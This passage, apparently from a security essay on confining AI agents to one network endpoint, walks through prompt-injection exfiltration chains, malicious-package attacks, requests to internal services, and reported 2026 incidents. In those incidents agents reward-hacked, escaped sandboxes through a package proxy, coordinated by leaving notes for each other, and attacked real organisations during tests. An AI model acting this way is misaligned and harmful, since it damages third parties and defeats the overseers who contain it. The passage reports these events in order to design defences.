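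*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists three advantages of explicit policies. People can explain each decision by pointing to a rule, check the rules against a specification, and tighten the rules without losing existing protection. Classifiers don't offer the third advantage. After Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, helped Anthropic strengthen auto mode, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The change was worthwhile, but Anthropic could find that out only by rerunning the tests.

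These advantages shrink as the proxy's job becomes more complicated. A proxy for one endpoint can compare each request with a fixed method and path, but one for 205 domains may have to distinguish an upload to a code host that is part of the task from one that is a leak. No simple rule can express "do not share sensitive data", and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes turning such instructions into precise rules as an unsolved research problem.

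Some systems use another language model to decide whether to allow each request, which brings back the uncertainty that the restriction was supposed to avoid. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that if a monitor correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. This is a much bigger problem for a long allowlist that needs case-by-case judgement than for a single fixed endpoint.

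The endpoint is harder to check than the proxy because it usually runs on another company's machines, so the operator has to rely on documentation, contracts and the provider's reputation. A model endpoint requires little extra trust, since anyone who uses a hosted model already trusts its provider with everything the agent reads. Each additional destination on the allowlist requires trust in another service that the agent may not need.

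## How the restriction limits outside attackers

An outside attacker can steal data through an agent only if several steps succeed in order. A container with one permitted endpoint blocks the last step, in which the data leaves the container, but the earlier steps can still succeed.

### The steps of a theft

GitHub Next explains its agent firewall with an example of a planted comment. The attack has four steps:

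1. The attacker plants the text. They post a comment on a project's public issue page, where people report bugs, asking the reader to run a certain command.
2. The agent reads it. Someone asks the agent to deal with the issue, and the harness adds the comment to the model's input.
3. The agent gets hold of private data. The command reads the token that gives the agent access to the project on GitHub.
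4. The data goes out. The same command sends the token to the attacker's website.

The attacker's website isn't on the firewall's allowlist, so the proxy refuses the connection and logs the attempt. The token never leaves the machine.

The restriction does much less to prevent the earlier steps. An agent that can't browse the web will come across fewer planted instructions, but it still reads any issues, emails or documents that someone puts in the container. It can also open any private file there.

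Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Silent Egress* with an agent that summarised web pages. They put a secret key in the agent's input and hid instructions in the pages telling the agent to send the key to an outside server. The agent contacted that server in 423 of 480 runs. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer the user saw looked harmless, so someone who checked only the answer would have missed the theft.

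The researchers then compared defences by testing each one 30 times against a version of the attack that always worked on the unprotected agent. The table shows some of the results.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| A warning in the agent's standing instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Labels marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
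| Warning and labels together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |

With the allowlist in place, the agent obeyed the attacker in 100% of trials, but the attack succeeded in 0%. The 0% is unsurprising, because the researchers deliberately chose a server that was clearly off the list. The allowlist did not make the agent less likely to obey the attacker. The agent used a small model, qwen2.5:7b, with the key in plain view, and newer commercial models resist simple attacks like these much better.

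Real attacks can have more steps. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) sorts 36 incidents and studies into seven stages, including stages where the attacker's instructions survive into later sessions or spread to other systems. Data theft was the most common goal. In two of the 36 cases, the attacker could control the agent remotely by having it keep fetching new instructions from the internet. A container with one permitted endpoint also blocks this, unless the endpoint can fetch the instructions for the agent.

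### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the general form of these thefts. An agent is vulnerable if it has all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images that an attacker can influence
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data to the attacker

An attacker can steal data through an email assistant because the assistant can read a private inbox, anyone can write to that inbox, and the assistant can send replies. Taking away any one of these three conditions prevents the theft.

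In later posts, collected as *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison argues that the agent's ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to remove. Many agents are useful only because they can see private data, and almost any document they read could contain planted text. But a coding agent can often do its work without contacting a stranger's server. In his original article, Willison lists more than a dozen products with this kind of weakness, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, and says that vendors usually fixed it by closing the route by which data could leave.

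OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an optional ChatGPT setting, applies the same idea by limiting web browsing to saved copies of pages and turning off several features that contact outside services. OpenAI says the setting helps prevent the "final stage" of a data theft but doesn't stop planted instructions from reaching the model. It doesn't affect network access in Codex, so developers have to restrict their coding agents separately.

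Blocking most outbound access may not be enough to prevent data theft. In July 2026, Willison described a gap in the limits on which addresses Claude's web-fetching tool could open. The tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and a researcher built a site that used those links to extract the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

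Allowlists can also go out of date. Brodt and colleagues describe a 2025 attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. A domain that Salesforce trusted had expired, and an attacker could buy it for $5 and use it to collect customer data. An operator with a single permitted endpoint has only one domain to track.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the trifecta, recommending that an agent have no more than two of three properties in a session until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The first two properties are much the same as Willison's, but the third is the ability to "change state or communicate externally". Changing state includes deleting a file or altering a record. By this standard, an agent in a sealed container still has all three properties if it reads untrusted material, has private data and can change important files. The network restriction prevents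 an attacker from stealing the data, but the attacker could still trick the agent into damaging the files.

### A theft that the user requested

In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, mentioned at the start, the planted text came from the user, an employee who pasted a prompt into Claude Code. Most of the prompt read like routine instructions, but its setup steps included reading the file that holds the user's access keys for Amazon's cloud service, encoding the contents and sending them to an outside address. According to Anthropic, Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt.

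This figure shows that a model can fail almost every time in a situation its defences weren't designed for. It comes from one carefully written prompt, so it doesn't measure how often phishing works in general.

Those defences rely on what the user seems to want. If a web page tells the agent to upload someone's keys, a classifier can detect that the user never asked for an upload. In the exercise, the user had asked for it, so a classifier would have had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic's engineers point out that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

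The case also doesn't fit either of the usual two types of prompt injection. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) explains that in direct injection the user is the attacker, while in indirect injection the attacker controls outside material that the agent reads. In Anthropic's exercise, the user entered the attacker's instructions and was also the victim, so a system that trusts only its user would have trusted those instructions.

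An egress block would have stopped the upload, because the outside address would not have been on the allowlist. Anthropic also recommends keeping the key file out of the agent's reach, which would have stopped the attack a step earlier. Using both is safer, because an attacker who knew the allowlist could have sent the keys through a permitted service, as in the Cowork disclosure.

After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat service. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the staff had accidentally put the attack where other agents could find it. They added a distinctive piece of text to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

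### Malicious packages

Once an attacker's own code is running, they no longer have to fool the model. Most software depends on packages, which are code that other people have published. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* that npm, the main package system for JavaScript, automatically runs a package's installation scripts with the user's full privileges. A malicious package can therefore collect keys and send them to its author before anyone uses the package.

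SC Media's *Namastex npm packages compromised in 'CanisterWorm' supply chain attack* (2026) reports that in April 2026, attackers added a secret-collecting script to two npm packages that together had about 8,000 weekly downloads. One of the packages was a tool for using AI coding agents.

Agents often install packages without checking where they come from. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) gave agents ordinary-looking projects whose setup instructions pointed to unsafe packages. The agents usually noticed obvious misspellings of well-known package names, but almost all of the nine combinations of model and harness missed packages from untrusted servers. The harness mattered as well as the model. In one test, changing only the harness reduced the detection rate from 10 out of 10 runs to 9 out of 30, but the harness that did worse in that test did better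 on a variant of the same attack.

Bagmar and Saraf counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installation, since a warning afterwards comes too late. Tools that scan packages for malicious code help, but the 11 that Guo and colleagues tested caught between 44% and 99% of malicious packages, depending on the tool.

If a container can reach only a model endpoint, the agent can't download the package, and a copy that is already installed can't contact its author. Neither protection depends on recognising the package. Willison raised another example after Anthropic published its results for auto mode. An agent follows a project's instructions to fetch a helper program before running the tests, and the program steals every file it can read. Willison didn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this. In the restricted container, the download would fail.

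The weak point is the preparation of the container, when someone has to install the project's packages, usually with an internet connection. A malicious installation script can steal data at this stage. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping keys and private files out of the preparation stage. Bagmar and Saraf also recommend automatically checking each package's name, source and version before any of its code runs, which removed most of this weakness in their tests.

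### Requests to internal services

Some attackers want to use the agent to reach a company's internal systems. An agent on a company server can often connect to databases and control panels that an outsider can't. On a rented cloud machine, it may also be able to reach the metadata address, where programs look up information about the machine, often including temporary access keys. Some internal services accept any request from the right machine without a password.

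For *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) built a concert-ticket website to test this. Its chatbot could fetch web addresses, and the same machine had a control panel that only local programs could reach. They asked the chatbot to check for other services, reveal customer records and delete data. They tested seven models in April 2026, with ten attempts at each attack.

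Llama 3.3 70B carried out all four types of direct attack every time, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Gemini 3 Pro Preview refused two types but revealed private records in 7 of 10 attempts and carried out a forbidden change in all 10. The attempts at each attack took place in one continuous conversation, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones.

The researchers then added a list of permitted addresses to the chatbot's standing instructions, which stopped every direct attack. They also hid an instruction in a concert review, along with a claim that the list now included the control panel. Llama followed the instruction in all ten attempts, compared with six out of ten before they added the list.

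An attacker can persuade the model that an allowlist in its instructions has changed, because the model receives both the list and the attack as text. A firewall or proxy enforces its allowlist outside the model, so persuading the model doesn't change the list. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend blocking connections to the machine itself, private networks and cloud metadata addresses unless they are clearly needed, but they didn't test this defence.

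Starting a container with `--network none` already blocks the agent from all internal services outside the container, including a control panel on the host. The agent can still reach any service that the operator runs inside the container. The proxy can't contact internal services on the agent's behalf because its destination is fixed. Internal services should still require a password in case the block fails.

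### What an attacker can still do

An attacker who controls the agent can change or delete any file the agent has permission to write to. The simplest protection is to mount files as read-only or give the agent a copy. Cowork also has a mode that lets Claude write files but not delete them. This suits an agent that adds documents to a shared folder, but the agent could still overwrite something, so a backup is still useful.

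File access should also be narrow, to limit what the agent can damage or steal. GitHub's firewall leaves this to the operator and lets the agent read any file its user account can open. A folder the agent is allowed to use can still contain a shortcut to a file elsewhere, so Anthropic advises developers to work out where a shortcut leads before checking whether the agent may use it.

An attacker may still be able to corrupt the agent's results. OpenAI warns that instructions hidden in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer in Lockdown Mode. With a coding agent, the result could be a deliberate security hole. Having a person review the changes before anyone uses them helps guard against this, but reviewers can miss things. Brodt and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security company Trail of Bits in which GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, added a backdoor (a hidden way into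 a program) that could pass human code review. Unrelated changes are easier to spot if the agent has a small, clearly defined task.

An attacker can still get a network-restricted agent to hide private data in its output. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agents that use tools, includes attacks in which an agent writes private data to a log that the attacker reads later. A restricted agent could do the same in a report that its user then publishes. Opening the output can also leak data. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork that let the agent send its user an email that leaked data when opened, because the message loaded images from an outside website. Reviewers should therefore open the agent's work in a program that doesn't load anything from the internet. If the work will be public, it is safest not to give the agent private data.

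Anthropic warns that instructions planted by an attacker can survive in an agent's memory, its project instructions or a shared folder, and load again each time the agent starts. An attack that fails in a restricted container could then succeed in a later session with internet access. Destroying the container removes instructions stored inside it, but not those in a folder on the host. The operator can make instruction files read-only and review any other files that the next session will load.

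An attacker's text can reach the agent in the endpoint's replies if the model provider searches the web for the agent or if the permitted endpoint is a code host. A model call without web search avoids this. When an agent needs outside material, a program can check it before it reaches the model. Anthropic says that a small, fast model can do this, though the check adds a delay and isn't perfect. Anthropic prefers live checks because a successful attack appears in the log only as an ordinary authorised request.

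In GitHub's design, the host's firewall lets the proxy connect to any address, so an attacker who took over the proxy through a bug would have unrestricted internet access. A firewall rule that limits the proxy to the model service would reduce the damage.

The harness can also have flaws. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks in which Claude Code ran code from a project before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for an answer before it reads the project's settings. If the harness runs inside the container, the network restriction also applies to any code that such an attack starts.

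## How the restriction limits the agent's own search for ways to finish its task

An agent can cause harm even when no attacker is involved, because its training rewards it for finishing tasks. Agents are commonly trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. The score usually depends only on the result, such as whether the code passes its tests. If one attempt solves the problem and another finds a file containing the answer, both may get full marks, and the model learns to look for answer files as well as to solve problems.

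Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as completing a task in an unintended way to get a higher reward or to get it more easily. Most cases are simple, such as finding the answer on a public website or in a project's edit history. The agent that downloaded the developers' own fix in the patching benchmark used the same kind of shortcut. AI developers can't simply train agents to avoid all shortcuts, because users often want agents to take them. Someone who asks for a sorting function is usually happy for the agent to use an existing one.

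An agent in effect searches through possible actions, trying one, reading the result and trying another if it fails. It may try any action that looks likely to finish the task unless its training, instructions or environment rules that action out. An operator's instructions can forbid only the shortcuts the operator thinks of, but closing the network removes all shortcuts that need a connection.

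The network restriction doesn't prevent shortcuts inside the container. In one training task that OpenAI describes, an agent had to publish a post on a local social media site and make its "updated" time show a particular value. The site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gained administrator rights and changed the time directly, and the grader gave it a positive score. This didn't require internet access, and few people writing such a task would think to forbid it.

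### How this differs from prompt injection

A prompt injection attack puts an attacker's text in the agent's input, where a filter can look for it, and the resulting action usually conflicts with the user's request. With reward hacking, all the input may be legitimate and the action does serve the user's request, so a classifier has to judge whether the agent went too far. That is harder than spotting an instruction to email someone's passwords to a stranger.

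A stuck agent may also keep trying until it succeeds or runs out of time. OpenAI reports that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit the limits of a sandbox. A newer model that can work towards a goal for a long time often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox.

Companies also run agents on the same kind of task thousands of times. Suppose each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding and using a hidden route to the internet. The chance that at least one of 20,000 runs does so is about 86%, by the formula given earlier for repeated attacks. If a run uses such a route during training and the grader rewards it, later runs become more likely to do the same.

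An agent cannot connect through a network route that doesn't exist, however many times it tries. But an agent looking for any way to finish its task may also test the proxy and the permitted service for flaws, whereas a prompt injection usually tells the agent to make one particular connection. The restriction therefore has to withstand a more thorough search than most prompt injections would cause.

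### Anthropic's review of actions on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. The company sorted them into four categories. The last column of the table gives an assessment of what would have happened in a container whose only network access was for model calls, with no tools run by the provider.

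| What Claude did | Would the restricted container prevent it? |
| --- | --- |
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Yes, unless the flawed server is inside the container or is the permitted endpoint |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have | Yes |
| Worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee | Yes, unless the data is already in the container |
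| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool | Yes, because the tool would be off. A firewall alone would not stop a tool that runs on the provider's machines |

Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that the agents in these cases had been looking for information online. One of them sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Some of the other websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

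Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less serious than the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. It left out the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't easily check that assessment. The cases vary enough that an instruction such as "do not hack anything" would cover the first category but not obviously the form or the shortened links.

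Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). According to Сизов, the company will keep that access off until it is confident it can control its agents. Anthropic also said its alignment training, which teaches models to behave as their developers intend, was not yet sufficient for skills such as web search and operating a computer.

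This decision is fairly strong evidence that a network restriction is useful. Anthropic can retrain its own models and read their reasoning, which most operators can't, and it still chose to restrict their network access. But the decision applies only to internal evaluations, where the company can choose tasks that work offline, so it doesn't show that agents whose job is to use the web should lose access to it.

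In another test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%. The figure comes from one kind of task without the usual safeguards, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. The institute no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

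### The causes of OpenAI's July 2026 incident

OpenAI's July 2026 incident is the best-documented case of agents getting past a network restriction to finish a task. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and three other institutions. According to Willison (2026), each of its 898 tasks requires an agent to turn a report of a real security flaw in popular software into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the most its models could do.

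The sandbox's only permitted network path was an internal proxy that stored copies of open-source software packages (Borah, 2026, *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident*). This shared package service could reach the internet, and agents used it to get out of the sandbox and break into systems at Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

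#### Tasks that nobody had solved

The difficulty of the tasks was a major cause. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes to each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

These figures don't prove that all 198 tasks were impossible, since some may just have been very hard. After working at OpenAI for six days, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) similarly found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually ones that had accidentally been given impossible tasks.

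A network restriction can make a task impossible, as happened in earlier training runs. In May 2026, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents stored on Google Drive, but it had no internet access and so no legitimate way to read them. OpenAI had not intended this. The agent spent a long time on the problem and tried unsuccessfully to reach the documents through the package service. A few days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note on the package service asking other agents to upload it.

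An operator who restricts an agent's network access should check that the agent can still do each task with what is in the container. If a task needs a document from the web, someone has to copy it in beforehand. Otherwise the agent has a reason to look for a way around the restriction. The agent also needs an acceptable way to report that it can't finish, and a grader that scores an honest report at least as high as a successful cheat.

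#### More time and a wrong guess about the grader

OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe the sandbox and find the other agents' notes. Persistence is useful in ordinary work, such as trying more than one fix for a bug. But an agent that has run out of reasonable ideas and still has plenty of time will start trying unreasonable ones. A limit on time or turns, like the half hour in the patching benchmark, reduces this risk, but it also stops some long tasks that the agent would have finished properly.

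The agents also guessed wrong about how OpenAI would score them. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. After reading the benchmark's public paper and code, they concluded that the grader would also check whether they had found the answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the further break-ins couldn't have raised their scores.

The two investigations differ slightly on the motive. OpenAI says the search for solutions online was a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, since many were already confident that their task was impossible. Both accounts describe agents trying to pass the test by cheating. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) similarly found that the models at both companies seemed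 focused on finishing their evaluations, not on goals of their own.

An operator could not easily have predicted these actions from the task, since an agent had nothing to gain by breaking into Hugging Face. The agents acted on a mistaken belief about what the grader wanted.

#### Habits from training

Some of this behaviour had already earned rewards during training. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files, inspect network settings and test the limits of tools became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. In a few cases, agents meant to work alone also learned to leave messages for each other in shared systems. OpenAI thinks this grew out of legitimate training in which agents worked together through an official tool.

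A network restriction applied only during the final test may come too late. If the training environment has gaps and the grader rewards agents for using them, training may make the model better at finding gaps and more inclined to look for them.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first blocked all outgoing connections from its research containers, then allowed some again under new rules. The table compares the setup before the incident with the changes OpenAI described in August 2026, some of which were still under way.

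| Part of the setup | Before the incident | After the incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software packages | Agents used a shared service that could contact the internet | OpenAI removed the service from the research container system |
| Internet access for high-risk work | Some tasks had no direct access, but could reach services that did | No direct or indirect access, except to a cached web service where a specific task needs it |
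| Separation from the host | A separate container for each run | A small virtual machine for high-risk or untrusted code |
| Network rules | Strictness varied by task | Separate layers of rules at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster of machines |
| Control of the rules | Agents could use a compromised service to get around them | Added controls to stop agents and compromised services from changing the rules or opening new paths |

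The ban on indirect access is the most important change for a container with one permitted endpoint, because OpenAI must now count everything the endpoint can reach (R(e) in the earlier formula).

With separate layers, one mistake should not open the whole network. If an agent breaks out of its sandbox, the rules in the surrounding cluster still apply to it. This works only if the layers can fail independently. Two firewalls that both allow traffic to the same flawed service would give little extra protection.

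The changes delayed research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models that the company planned to release. OpenAI also paused any research run in which a model could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. A significant number of runs were still waiting in mid-August. Much of the delay came from rebuilding a large system that already depended on shared services, so a company that starts with one narrow endpoint would have less to rebuild.

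### Whether one permitted service is enough

The incident shows that permitting only one destination is not enough if that destination can do many things. The package service would have raised a concern under each of the five questions about an endpoint.

An operator who asked what the package service could do would have found two problems without discovering any flaw. The shared login that OpenAI had given the agents for downloading packages also let them store files, so they didn't need a flaw to leave each other notes. OpenAI also knew that the service had internet access, because the service needed it to fetch packages. The agents did get out through flaws that were unknown at the time, and OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox.

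Agents took control of the service in late June, and OpenAI discovered this on 5 July, after the service had stopped working. The company blocked the known weaknesses, removed the shared login from new runs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the same service. If a company fixes only the flaws it knows about, an agent may still find another. Removing the service's internet access, or the service itself, doesn't require the company to find every flaw first.

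The network rules partly worked. On 9 July, one agent broke out of its container and gained full control of the virtual machine around it. It then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound controls still blocked it because they were enforced outside the sandbox. The agent got out only by going back to the package service, which OpenAI had left open.

A bare model call would have removed this opening, but not every risk. An agent that can find new flaws in a package service might also find one in a proxy or a model server, although a proxy that accepts only one kind of request gives it much less to attack.

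### How much the model and the harness matter

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would try to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym tasks. Using the harness and standing instructions from its public products, instead of the simpler prompts it used for research models, could reduce the rate of these attempts by a factor of more than 100. Those product instructions encourage the agent to stay within its task and avoid harmful actions.

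This is a large effect for a change that needs no new training. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and "could fall" describes a favourable result, which may not be the average. The company also designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong, so a model that behaves well on a repeat of that incident may still find some other shortcut.

The value of a hundredfold reduction depends on how common the behaviour was initially. The table shows the chance that at least one of 20,000 runs finds and uses a way out, assuming the runs are independent. The rates are illustrative, but Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments.

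| Chance per run at first | At least one in 20,000 runs | After a hundredfold reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Almost 100% | 86% |
| 0.1% | Almost 100% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 86% | 2% |

Better instructions can make a serious incident unlikely if the behaviour is already rare, but if it is common, an incident remains likely over many runs. For someone who runs an agent a few times a day, a hundredfold reduction may matter more than anything else in the setup.

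The runs in July were not independent, so the true figures could be better or worse. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Once it began, over 90% of the agents active on the message board joined. If better instructions had stopped the first few agents, the rest might never have started. But a single agent that ignored the instructions could have recruited others.

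The agents' written reasoning shows why it is hard to rely on instructions and training alone. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and left. One noted that it should not harm real systems and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as permission, though the sender had no authority to grant permission. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust such messages. It is also training them to ask for help or stop when a task is broken or impossible, which addresses the cause more directly.

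Monitoring might also have helped. OpenAI says its current system, which reads its models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, and a warning helps only if someone acts on it. In late May, one internal team had already seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

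Measures inside the model and limits outside it also suit different situations. A customer normally runs an agent with its full harness and instructions. A laboratory that wants to know how dangerous a model could be has to remove some of those safeguards, or it would measure their effect too. It then relies more on the network restriction, just when the agent is most likely to probe it. The same applies to a model early in training, before it has learned to stay within its task.

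### The AI-boxing objection

Before today's agents existed, writers on the risks of very capable AI discussed "AI boxing", which means keeping such a system on an isolated computer and letting it communicate with only a few people. The main objection is that the system could still act through those people, either by persuading them to let it out or by giving them advice that has the effect it wants once they follow it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in a 2010 essay on superintelligence that a system would be useless if it were sealed off so well that it had no effect on anyone.

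In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tried to show that a boxed AI could persuade people to release it. He played the AI in text conversations with people who were confident they would keep it in. He persuaded his first two opponents to release it, then succeeded in one of three later games with more money at stake. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge how he did it. Five games between people can't show how persuasive an AI would be, but they suggest that confidence in one's own judgement is a poor safeguard.

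An agent may have reason to ask people for help with its task. During the July incident, one agent suggested emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access. It raised the concern that this would be manipulation and asked the other agents to agree or object, and one rejected the idea. In a container that can reach only a model endpoint, the agent couldn't have sent the email. It could still have recommended in its final report that someone contact the owner, and a reader might have done so.

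A network restriction can be useful even though it can't control what people do with an agent's answers. An agent with internet access can try thousands of actions before anyone notices. If it has to act through a person, each action waits until someone reads the request and decides whether to carry it out. This slows the agent's search for ways to finish its task and gives the person a chance to refuse. The advantage disappears if a company sends the agent's output straight into another automated system.

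Some answers also need less trust than others. If an agent writes a sorting function, a reviewer can test it without relying on the agent's description of it, but advice on which company to buy is much harder to check. Even for code, some of the tests should be ones the agent has never seen and can't edit, since an agent that games a grader during training may also game its user's tests.

The hardest case is an agent that asks for more access. OpenAI wants its agents to stop and ask when a task is impossible, and in a closed container they may often be right that they need something from outside. But an agent asking a person to open the network is the danger described in the boxing objection. The operator can reduce this danger by checking the task independently instead of relying on the agent's argument. If the agent does need a document, someone can copy it into the container and leave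 the network closed.

These replies work better for today's agents than for a system far more persuasive than any person. Such a system might convince a careful reviewer that a harmful change was safe, or give advice with consequences no reviewer could foresee. Closing the network would still block its direct connections, but its operators would also have to limit what they ask it and which answers they act on.

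## How to check that the restriction is in force

A container usually looks the same whether its network block works or has failed, because the agent starts, calls the model and finishes most of its tasks either way. In 2026, Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests for months in environments that it wrongly believed had no internet access. It discovered the mistake only after OpenAI's July incident led it to search its own records.

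### Tests that were not sealed off

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

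Anthropic began its review on 23 July and searched 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. This larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

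| Model | How it reached the internet | What it did there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | Through other machines in the exercise | Entered an outside organisation's system and read one person's data |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Directly from its container | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and copied and changed user records |
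| Claude Mythos 5 | With login details it found during the exercise | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed |
| Internal research model | Through other machines in the exercise | Entered an outside company's system, then stopped when it recognised the company as real |

Semafor reports that models from three of Irregular's customers, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests, and that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

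The accounts differ on why the connection was open. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the access as unintentional. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites a source who said that the environment had internet access to make the tests realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If the source is right, one side may have wanted the connection open while the other assumed it was closed. Whichever account is correct, testing the connection would have shown that it was open and exposed any disagreement.

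Reading transcripts was a poor way to find the problem. The six runs in the first search were about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Irregular adds that the incidents usually came hundreds of turns into a run, and that the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks the model is supposed to make. A connection test could have found the problem before the first run, because the connection was open whether or not the model used it.

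### Why a sentence in the prompt is not a boundary

In July, Anthropic said that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. In September, it said that this account had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

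Mythos 5 provided the clearest example. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results from its run, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the run, the original model had clearly described the evidence as real in only 1% of its steps. The figures are not fully comparable, because the copies had to answer a direct question and the original model often didn't discuss the matter. But in 72% of its steps, the original model described what it saw as part of the simulation.

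The false statement in the prompt may have contributed. A model that has been told "You do not have internet access" can easily conclude that any website it reaches must be fake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead, an instruction that still makes sense if the network turns out to be open.

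Instructions help. When researchers replayed part of the Opus 4.7 run with a firm note from the operator that access was prohibited, the model stopped attacking the real company in every replay. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. The runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction at the start could be more than a thousand turns old by the time it mattered.

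Anthropic says the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In a simulated version of the exercise, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. These rates are probably higher than in a fixed test, because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour.

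### When the access is deliberate

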